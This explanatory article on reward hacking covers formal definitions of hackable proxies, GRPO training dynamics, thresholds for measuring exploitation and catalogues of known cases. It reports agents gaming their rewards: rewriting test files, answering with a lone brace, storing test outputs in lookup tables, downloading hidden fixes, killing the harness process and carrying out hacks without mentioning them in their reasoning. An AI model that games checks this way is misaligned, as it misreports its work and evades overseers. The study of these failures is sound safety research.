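# Hackable rewards and exploited rewards: which flaws reinforcement-learning agents find

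## Rewards, proxies and how a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers seldom write a rule that matches exactly what they want, and where the two differ, an agent can score well by doing something nobody asked for. Researchers call this reward hacking. Agents exploit only some of the flaws in a reward, and the ones they leave unexploited include flaws that would have earned high scores.

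In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the classic case of an agent exploiting a flaw in its reward, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% above human players.

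A reinforcement-learning agent may fail to exploit even a glaring flaw in its reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model as the only judge of its answers. The judge had a balanced accuracy of about 98% on ordinary answers, but it marked a lone "{" correct on 63% of the test problems. The starting model solved only about 17% of the study's hard problems, so printing a brace should have brought it several times as much reward as doing the maths. Yet in one full training run against this judge, only five of the 76,800 outputs fell into any of the 14 kinds of junk answer the researchers were watching for, and the model did not learn to repeat any of them. It did learn to exploit the same judge after the researchers added junk answers to its earlier training examples.

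### The terms

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as a function π that gives the probability of each available action in each state of the world. The value of the policy, J(π), is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the setup is simpler for language models: the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. The policy is then the model itself, or more exactly the probability it gives each possible response. The model answers the same prompt differently on different tries, and training depends on that variety.

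The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward stands in for it during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed in which both are exact. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of a few given numbers once and equals a target. It receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and the researchers use it only for measurement, not for training.

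A loophole is a flaw in the proxy that rewards unwanted behaviour. In this example, the loophole is that the model may edit both files. An exploit is a behaviour that collects reward through the loophole, and one loophole can allow several exploits. Here the model can rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it already knows how to reach. Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their models almost always overrode the test when it cheated, while another always changed the target. Hackable is a separate term, which Skalse and colleagues use for a proxy and a true reward that rank some pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not training ever moves from one policy to the other.

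The verifier is the program or model that judges an output and so sets the reward. For mathematics it may compare final answers, and for code it may run tests. Where no rule can check an answer, developers often use a language model as judge, as in the brace case, or a reward model trained on human preferences. In the boat race, the game's own scoring set the reward.

Outside a test bed like *Countdown-Code*, the true reward is often unavailable during training, so exploitation can look like progress. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that, on two reasoning tasks, accuracy on the training problems climbed steeply as the model came to rely on loopholes, while accuracy on separate test problems stagnated or fluctuated.

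### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), describes the training loop. Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model or other verifier scores them. A formula converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output did than a baseline. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters, and the adjusted policy writes the outputs for the next batch. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. Lyu and colleagues used eight outputs for each of 32 prompts and ran the loop 300 times.

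*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) summarizes policy-gradient methods as raising the probability of actions with above-average reward and lowering the probability of the rest. When the verifier returns only a score, the update uses no other information about an output's quality. Two outputs to the same prompt that both score 1 therefore get the same advantage, even if one is a careful derivation and the other a trick.

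An output that becomes more likely appears more often in the next batch, where it can earn more reward and become more likely still. The same process that makes a language model better at mathematics can also make a rare exploit common.

### GRPO and a group of eight

Training methods differ in where the baseline comes from. An older one, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each output with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt:

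advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or word fragment) in the output receives this same number. The full method also clips large changes in token probabilities and, in its original form, adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

Take eight outputs to one maths problem, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with a single success. The group mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The success lies 0.875 above the mean and each failure 0.125 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of 1/8 × 7/8, which is about 0.331. The success therefore gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight numbers sum to zero, so the one success weighs as much as the seven failures together. (This follows the convention of Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three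 Operations on One Number*, who divide by eight when they compute the variance. The formula that Lyu and colleagues use divides by seven and gives +2.47 and −0.35, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Now suppose the one success was a lone brace that a lenient judge accepted, and the seven failures were honest attempts that went wrong. The brace still gets +2.65, and each honest attempt still gets −0.38, even one that was a single mistake away from the right answer. An accepted exploit gains most when few other outputs in its group succeed, which tends to happen on hard prompts.

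Bay and Yearick proved a compact formula for the update that one prompt produces when rewards are 0 or 1, leaving aside the clipping and the penalty:

update = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the rewarded outputs more likely, and s₋ is the same for the unrewarded ones. In the example, σ is 0.331, and the update moves the model away from the seven honest failures and towards the brace. When all eight outputs get the same reward, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is a familiar nuisance on problems too hard for the model, where every attempt fails, but it also happens when all eight outputs are exploits and the verifier accepts them all. At that point the prompt no longer moves the policy away from the exploit, because the group contains no better output to compare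 it with.

### What the policy never tries

An output that the policy never produces gets no score, and hence no advantage, so it has no term of its own in the update. Training does not directly reinforce an exploit until the policy happens to try it, however much reward the exploit would earn.

Experiments in which models try to answer correctly, rather than exploit the reward, show most clearly how firm this limit can be. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task for which the starting model never sampled a correct answer. None of the four received any reward in training, and none could solve the task afterwards, although two of them ran for about five times as long as the others. In an easier setting, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods learned the task. *Do Not Step Into the Same River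 Twice* (2025) uses the term "exploration stagnation" for the condition in which a model's initial ability limits what it can learn, because it learns only from its own outputs. The same limit should apply to exploits, because the update also treats an exploit as an output with a score.

An output that never appears in one run may appear in a longer one. Suppose a model answers with a bare brace once in a million outputs, and this rate doesn't change. A run of 76,800 outputs then has about a 7% chance of containing at least one such answer. If the rate were one in ten thousand, the run would almost certainly contain several.

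The limit applies only to direct reinforcement, because the rate can change in other ways. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of a sampled token, the probabilities of others must rise, including some that the model did not sample. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), tokens that were already likely gain disproportionately, so a strange answer such as a bare brace would probably gain little. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) allows somewhat more room for unlikely outputs to become likely. It distinguishes outputs of negligible probability from those likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples, and points out that training can move an output from one group to the other.

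Much therefore depends on where the policy starts. Lambert notes that in standard reinforcement learning the policy starts from random settings. A language model has already been trained on text and example answers, which makes it very likely to use mathematics on a maths problem and very unlikely to answer with a single brace.

### Three questions

Calling a reward "hackable", or reporting that a model "hacked" it, can run together three questions that have separate answers.

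Whether an exploit exists depends on the proxy, the true reward and the behaviours open to the agent, and checking for one need not involve any training. The lagoon in CoastRunners was there before any agent played, and Lyu and colleagues submitted fixed strings to their judges to discover what the judges would accept.

Another question is whether training reaches the exploit, meaning that the policy tries it during the run and the verifier rewards it. The answer depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, so it can change when the same verifier is used to train a different model.

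The last is whether training makes the exploit common. A few rewarded attempts among thousands of other outputs can have no lasting effect. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and measured when, if ever, at least half of a model's outputs became hacks. For the same starting model, the result depended on the order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied between repeats of an identical set-up. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach 50% hacks than one that had almost never hacked.

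In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning, giving each the same two editable files and therefore the same loophole. Two models learned to exploit it, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. A low rate of cheating at the end of a run does not by itself distinguish a model that never used the exploit from one that used it occasionally without the behavior becoming more common.

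## What makes a proxy reward hackable

A proxy and a true reward are hackable, in the sense that Skalse and colleagues gave the word, if the available policies include some pair, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

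Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy can give two policies the same score when one is truly better and still be unhackable. Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A constant reward, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, never ranks one policy above another. A reward that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is equivalent to it. Designers would like a proxy between these extremes, one that is simpler than the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. Whether one exists depends on which policies are available.

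### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward is a list of three numbers, one per room, and the robot's score is the sum for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, the robot has eight possible policies.

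| Proxy score | Rooms cleaned | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 | kitchen | 1 |
| 1 | attic, or bedroom | 1 |
| 1 | attic and kitchen, or bedroom and kitchen | 2 |
| 2 | attic and bedroom | 2 |
| 2 | all three | 3 |

Any change that raises the proxy score brings a net gain of at least one room that the proxy counts, and otherwise loses at most the kitchen. The true score may stay the same, as when the robot swaps the kitchen for the attic, but it cannot fall, so this proxy is unhackable.

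If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. Rough weights can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are safe when their combined value is less than that of any single thing the proxy includes. Even for this robot, they found no simple general rule short of comparing every set of rooms with every other.

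### Adding chance

The table covers only deterministic policies, in which the robot does the same thing every time. Reinforcement learning usually works with policies that give each action a probability, and with these included, the rewards [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1] become hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. On average it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it averages 0.6 on both. The proxy ranks the attic-only policy higher, although its true score is less than half as large.

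When the robot's behaviour was fixed, any gain on the proxy was at least one whole room, which was enough to make up for losing the kitchen. If the robot can act randomly, it can gain just a tenth of a room on the proxy and still lose the whole kitchen.

### Why almost every proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of available policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. Roughly, a set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, but the set of eight fixed cleaning policies does not, because slightly changing the action probabilities of any of the eight gives a policy outside the set.

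The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the number of times, on average, that the policy takes action a in state s, usually with later times counting for less. The value is the reward for each state and action multiplied by its visit count and added up:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The robot acts only once, so three probabilities describe its policy: a for cleaning the attic, b for the bedroom and k for the kitchen. The proxy value is a + b and the true value is a + b + k. Each policy is a point in a cube. Policies with the same proxy value lie on a plane through the cube, and policies with the same true value lie on a plane with a different tilt.

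The policy in the middle of the cube cleans each room half the time. A plane of equal proxy value and a plane of equal true value pass through it. These planes cross at an angle, so policies in one wedge between them have a higher proxy value and a lower true value. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering k by 0.2 moves the policy into this wedge, increasing the proxy value from 1.0 to 1.1 and reducing the true value from 1.5 to 1.4. An open set leaves room to move a little in every direction, so whenever the planes differ, some available policy lies in the wedge. To avoid this, the planes must coincide and both rewards must increase in the same direction. Because both values are linear, planes that match in one place match everywhere, so the two rewards must rank all policies alike.

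A proxy can be hackable even without erratic or incompetent policies that no decent training method would produce. Skalse and colleagues' theorem still applies if the only policies available are those within some small distance of the best possible score, or those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Suppose one policy for the robot cleans all three rooms with probability 0.98 and only the kitchen otherwise, which scores 1.96 on the proxy and 2.96 on the true reward. Another cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, which scores 1.98 on both. Both policies are almost deterministic and within 0.04 of the maximum proxy score, yet the second scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

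Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when treated as a proxy for everything people value. This counts against the common hope that such a reward could be safe to use without capturing all of those values.

### When only finitely many policies are available

Theorem 2 gives a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. For any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking of the policies. Because the policies' values change continuously, two policies must tie before they can swap places. With finitely many policies, there is a first moment when a ranking becomes a tie, and the reward at that moment is unhackable.

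The robot's proxy is such a stopping point. As the last number in [1, 1, 1] falls towards zero, every set of rooms that scored higher than another still does. At zero, cleaning the kitchen no longer affects the score, which produces ties but no reversals. At −0.1, cleaning all three rooms scores less than cleaning all but the kitchen, and the proxy has become hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem as first published omitted the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, as they always do when there are only two policies, any other reward keeps the whole ranking, reverses it or makes every policy equal. The correction is minor. A larger limitation is that Theorem 2 proves only that a suitable proxy exists. It gives no reason to think that a designer's proxy is suitable, and it does not cover the stochastic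 policies that most training methods adjust.

### How much the verdict means

If nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, calling one hackable conveys little about it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They chose a strict definition because they wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever path training takes through the possible policies. They assumed nothing about that path because training in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results vary.

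Elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. An unhackable proxy is safe on every path, but a hackable one may still be safe on the path that training takes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized randomly drawn proxies in small simulated environments and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of experiments, although nearly all such pairs of proxy and true reward are hackable under Theorem 1.

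Part of the problem is that every reversal involves two policies, and training may never come near one of them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. This policy would score badly on the dishwashing proxy and very well on the true reward, so it would form a reversal with almost any ordinary dishwashing policy. No training run would find it, and nobody would call the agent's failure to find it reward hacking. By contrast, an agent may learn a simple behaviour early in training that does well on the true reward but scores low on the proxy. This gives the designers confidence in the proxy, but the agent may then abandon the behaviour as training continues.

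Skalse and colleagues propose two ways to loosen the definition. An approximate version would ignore reversals in which the true values differ by less than some small amount. A probabilistic version would weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. They did not develop this second version, which would need assumptions about the training process.

### Comparing with a reference policy

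Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the strict definition treats sensible and absurd proxies alike. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do terribly, but few people would call that reward hacking, since the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also wanted a threshold below which the outcome counts as bad. Their definition uses a reference policy, which they call the base policy, both to identify sensible proxies and to set that threshold. The base policy could be typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

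A reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. The policy trained on average speed used cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Its true reward was about −57,400, against −2,280 for the reference policy. In their four other environments, the proxy was also correlated with the true reward at first, and training on it without restraint also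 led to a lower true reward than the reference policy's. Earlier work had already used three of the five environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits recognized cases, but not how common such cases are.

Whether the cleaning robot's proxy is hackable depends on the reference policy. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], every optimal policy cleans the attic and the bedroom, and the worst of them skips the kitchen, for a true score of 2. A reference policy that cleans each room independently with probability p has a true score of 3p. At p = 0.5 it scores 1.5, which is less than 2, so the proxy is not hackable. At p = 0.8 it scores 2.4, so the proxy is hackable. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.82 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The definition of Skalse and colleagues does not use a reference policy. Under it, the same proxy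 is unhackable if the robot's policies are deterministic and hackable if they are not.

The two definitions are closely related. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a flawed proxy using preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the corrected reward is not hackable under either definition. They apply the stricter definition to a set of only two policies, the reference policy and the one that is optimal for the corrected reward. With only these two policies, both definitions test nearly the same thing, which is whether the optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference. In effect, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition picks out one important reversal from the many that Theorem 1 guarantees.

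Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the reference policy may itself be very good, so falling short of it need not be harmful. A single threshold also doesn't measure how far short a policy falls. If the robot's reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.67, the proxy is hackable by a margin of only 0.01, yet it gets the same label as in the case of the blocked on-ramps. Marklund and colleagues make a similar criticism of the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because knowing that two rewards are hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be good or bad.

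Marklund and colleagues prefer to use the outcome without the agent as the baseline. If the house would otherwise stay dirty, that baseline is 0. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy neglects the kitchen but still cleans two rooms, so by this measure the designer is better off with the hackable proxy than without a robot.

### When the world model is wrong

An agent can also go astray when its reward is correct but its picture of the world is not. Some agents plan or train inside a learned world model, which predicts what state will follow each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* carries the definition of Skalse and colleagues over to this case. A world model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the real environment ranks them the other way, with the reward held fixed. ("Exploitable" here describes a possibility, like "hackable", and does not mean that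 any agent has made use of the error.)

The new proof compares the direction of change that raises a policy's value fastest in the model with the direction that does so in reality. The earlier proof does not carry over because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. If the two directions differ at any policy in an open set, some small change improves that policy in the model and worsens it in reality. If they agree throughout the set, the model and reality must rank all policies the same way. Any model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to reality is therefore exploitable on such a set, and Theorem 1 follows as a special case.

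Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. In the counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, a second earns it some of the time and a third never earns it. Every possible world model ranks the three in that order, so no model can be unexploitable without being equivalent to reality. The example is harmless because no model could mislead anyone about these policies, but it shows that a finite set of policies does not guarantee an unexploitable model that is not equivalent to reality.

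The paper then relaxes the definition by ignoring small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable only if, for some pair of policies, the model and reality disagree about which is better and each puts the difference at more than ε. This version allows a positive result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance (the most by which the model can misjudge the chance of any set of next states). No ε-exploitation is possible as long as the planning horizon is at most

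H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the per-step discount factor on future reward. If ε = 1 (a reversal worth one step of full reward) and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps would require δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The bound is tight, meaning that beyond it some models with that error are ε-exploitable.

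A similar guarantee for rewards would require a proxy that is nearly right everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues considered such bounds on the proxy's error but rejected them, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. When Lyu and colleagues' judge accepted a lone brace, it made the largest error possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

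### The path and the odds

All these definitions compare policies without regard to how training gets from one to another. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning the attic and the bedroom half the time and the kitchen always, with separate parameters controlling the three rooms. Training on the proxy [1, 1, 0] makes it clean the attic and bedroom more often. Cleaning the kitchen doesn't affect the proxy reward, so training doesn't push the robot to stop. It ends up cleaning all three rooms, and its true score rises from 2 to 3. Along the way, other policy changes would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but training doesn't move the robot toward them. If cleaning the kitchen used up time that the robot needed for the other rooms, training on the same proxy would push it to stop.

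The definitions also leave out how likely a policy is to try an exploit and so earn reward from it. By these definitions, the judge that Lyu and colleagues used was equally hackable in the run where the model learned to exploit the judge's flaws and in the run where it didn't.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that the starting policy very rarely produces, training on either one leads, for a time, to nearly the same policy. This holds even if every possible output contributes to each update, rather than only the sampled ones, because each output contributes in proportion to its probability. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy answering a single prompt. It also requires these outputs to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an exploit that is rare enough to ignore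 in a short run may not be in a long one.

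## What counts as exploitation, and what catalogues record

Exploitation, unlike hackability, is an event in a particular training run. A loophole counts as exploited once training has reinforced its use until the agent uses it often. For an agent that has finished training, a loophole counts as exploited if the agent uses it during testing or deployment.

Researchers who measure exploitation use different thresholds for calling it "common", and people who compile lists of known cases usually don't give a numerical threshold.

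### How far an exploit gets

An exploit can stall after the policy first samples it, after the verifier first rewards it, or after training begins to reinforce it, and so never dominate the policy's outputs.

In the run that produced five junk answers among 76,800 outputs, the exploits hardly progressed beyond being sampled. When Lyu and colleagues trained on easy problems, some kinds of junk answer were initially likely enough to earn about nine rewards from the judge in every step of 256 outputs, but they did not become common within 300 steps. Most honest answers to an easy problem also earn the reward, so a junk answer has little advantage.

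On hard problems, the exploits that passed the researchers' threshold had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before passing it. The first exploit to pass in each run had been rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate expected from the starting policy. Training was therefore already reinforcing these exploits before the step that the researchers counted as the start of exploitation.

A dominant exploit can also be replaced later in training. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted one frequent exploit and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The frequent exploit took hold first in every run. In three of them, the rarer one passed the threshold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the frequent one by step 300. Someone who examined only the finished models from those three runs would have recorded the rarer exploit and missed the earlier one.

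### Where to draw the line

Lyu and colleagues date the onset of each exploit separately. Every ten training steps, the policy answers 100 test problems twice. For each of the 14 kinds of junk answer, they calculate what share of the 200 outputs are of that kind, are wrong and are nevertheless accepted by the judge. An exploit's onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which this share is at least five percentage points (ten outputs) above its level before training. Subtracting the starting level keeps errors the judge was already making from being attributed to training, and requiring a second evaluation makes a false onset from a single odd batch less likely. Their main comparison came out the same way with thresholds from 2.5 to 10 points.

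Deng and colleagues count all hacks together towards their 50% threshold. A single training step at or above the threshold sets the onset, regardless of the starting level. If a run never reaches 50%, they record its last step as the onset, so a run with heavy hacking only at the very end gets the same figure as a run with none.

Another approach compares the proxy with the true reward without identifying the exploit responsible. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats a run as reward hacking if the share of outputs the verifier accepts rises while the share that are correct falls. A looser version would require only that the gap between the two widens, but that can happen while a model improves. If acceptance rises from 30% to 80% and correctness from 25% to 50%, the gap grows from 5 points to 30 although the model is right twice as often. Both versions can reveal an exploit that nobody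 thought to look for, because they don't require a description of it. However, both require access to the true reward, and neither distinguishes a deliberate-looking trick from an ordinary mistake that the verifier accepts.

These criteria can disagree completely about the same run. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and every exploit, and consider three imaginary runs:

| What happens in the run | One exploit up by 5 points | Half of outputs are hacks | Acceptance up, correctness down |
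|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit rises from 0% to 10% of outputs, and correct answers rise from 20% to 40% | Yes | No | No |
| Fourteen exploits each rise from 0% to 4%, and correct answers fall from 20% to 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hacks stay at 60% throughout, and correct answers stay at 30% | No | Yes, at the first step | No |

In the second run, hacks make up 56% of all outputs by the end, although no single hack's share rises by as much as five percentage points. In the third run, training changes nothing, and the policy was already hacking before it began.

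*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports experiments close to this last case. After fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, its two policies already hacked on 56.2% and 61.2% of test outputs. GRPO runs of only 320 outputs each raised these shares to 97.8% and 99.5%. For the first policy, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five repeats moved in the same directions. If the onset requires half of the outputs to be hacks, both policies had passed it before reinforcement learning began. That rule therefore does not capture the roughly 40 percentage points that training added, but comparing acceptance with correctness does show the change.

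The rise in a single exploit above its starting level is the best of these for finding out which loopholes training discovers, because it separates what training added from what was already there. The 50% rule is better suited to a team that wants to know how long it can train before most of the outputs are worthless. Saying that a run "was hacked" or "was not hacked" means little without stating the threshold.

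### Lists of known cases

Most experiments that measure exploitation in this way are recent, and earlier evidence was largely a collection of examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The CoastRunners agent did this, and so does a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark.

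Krakovna also keeps a master list of such cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which combines several older lists and is meant to be comprehensive and up to date. It covers both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeatedly altering them and keeping the variants that score best. Krakovna concedes that the category is somewhat vague, but she includes only clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal.

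One case raised in the discussion of the list involves a faulty world model. An agent trained inside a learned simulation of a video game in which monsters threw fireballs. It found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some attempts, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed.

An undated copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has 74 lines. The first invites readers to submit more cases through a form, so the copy contains at most 73 examples. Joel Lehman and colleagues assembled another well-known collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by asking researchers who worked with evolutionary algorithms for first-hand accounts of programs that had surprised them.

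These lists include only clear hacks, so they probably miss milder ones. In the first run in the table, for example, the exploit makes up 10% of the outputs of a model that is otherwise improving. That would meet Lyu and colleagues' criterion, but probably no one would think to submit it. The lists are mostly useful for showing what extreme exploitation looks like.

### A record kept during training

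In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company General Reasoning gives a more systematic account of its own training run. It trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The teams practised in 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and scoring.

The researchers audited the environments before launch and every one to three days during training, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. They searched the logs for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or fetching code from hosting sites. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant a fixed answer was earning credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

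By the end they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these dealt with crashes, broken tasks and similar faults. The fixes for reward hacks fell into six classes:

| Class | Typical flaw | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback or error messages contain the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | The same output every time earns much of the score | 16 |
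| Delegation | A program that agents should write from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution is still in the files, the version history or an online copy | 14 |
| Reward design | Doing nothing pays as well as playing well, or extra tool calls raise the reward | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The program stores the outputs for the known test inputs | 2 |

Some of the exploits were crude. One team of agents, asked to write a database server in the language Rust, submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. Another task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions finished with exactly that result.

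Other exploits took more work. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. They were given the test programs and an existing compiler, which they needed for the final steps of building a program. One agent ran the existing compiler on all the test programs and stored the results in a table. The designers had expected something like this and graded submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. Neither change affected the agent's table, which matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

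When researchers fixed one loophole, the agents often turned to another. In a set of software-repair tasks, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it from the history, agents downloaded the project or the fix from the internet in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

Zarov and colleagues write that many of the classes were first discovered through the agents' attempts rather than code review. They do not say how many. Even so, their report is good evidence that careful inspection can miss loopholes that training will find, though not that the attempts revealed every loophole.

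The table counts repaired repositories, not exploits. Sixty environments leaked reference answers, and they are counted whether or not any agent used those answers. At least one flaw, in an environment for testing cryptography software, came with no sign that an agent had exploited it. The environment multiplied the score on valid inputs by the score on invalid ones, so that always giving the same verdict would earn nothing. The researchers calculated that a program guessing at random would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation, but they describe this program only as a simulation.

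The record also includes unsuccessful attempts. In 25 environments, agents interfered with the system that ran them, for example by killing the process that carried out their commands. This ended their own sessions. The attempts went outside the rules but gained the agents nothing that training could reinforce.

### From a loophole to an entry

A case appears in any of these records only if a loophole exists, an optimizer finds it, and somebody notices and reports it. Each condition removes some cases, and those that remain are not a random sample.

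Spectacular exploits, such as a boat circling in flames, are the easiest to notice and need no audit. Zarov and colleagues' checks go well beyond such cases, but they also work better for some exploits than for others. A fixed answer stands out because many sessions end on the same score, and an enormous score stands out on its own. An exploit that earns varied, middling scores and leaves no known trace in the logs could escape all of the checks.

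A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an exploit, but not always. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that a model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over a small training run. Someone who relied only on the reasoning to detect hacks would have missed these.

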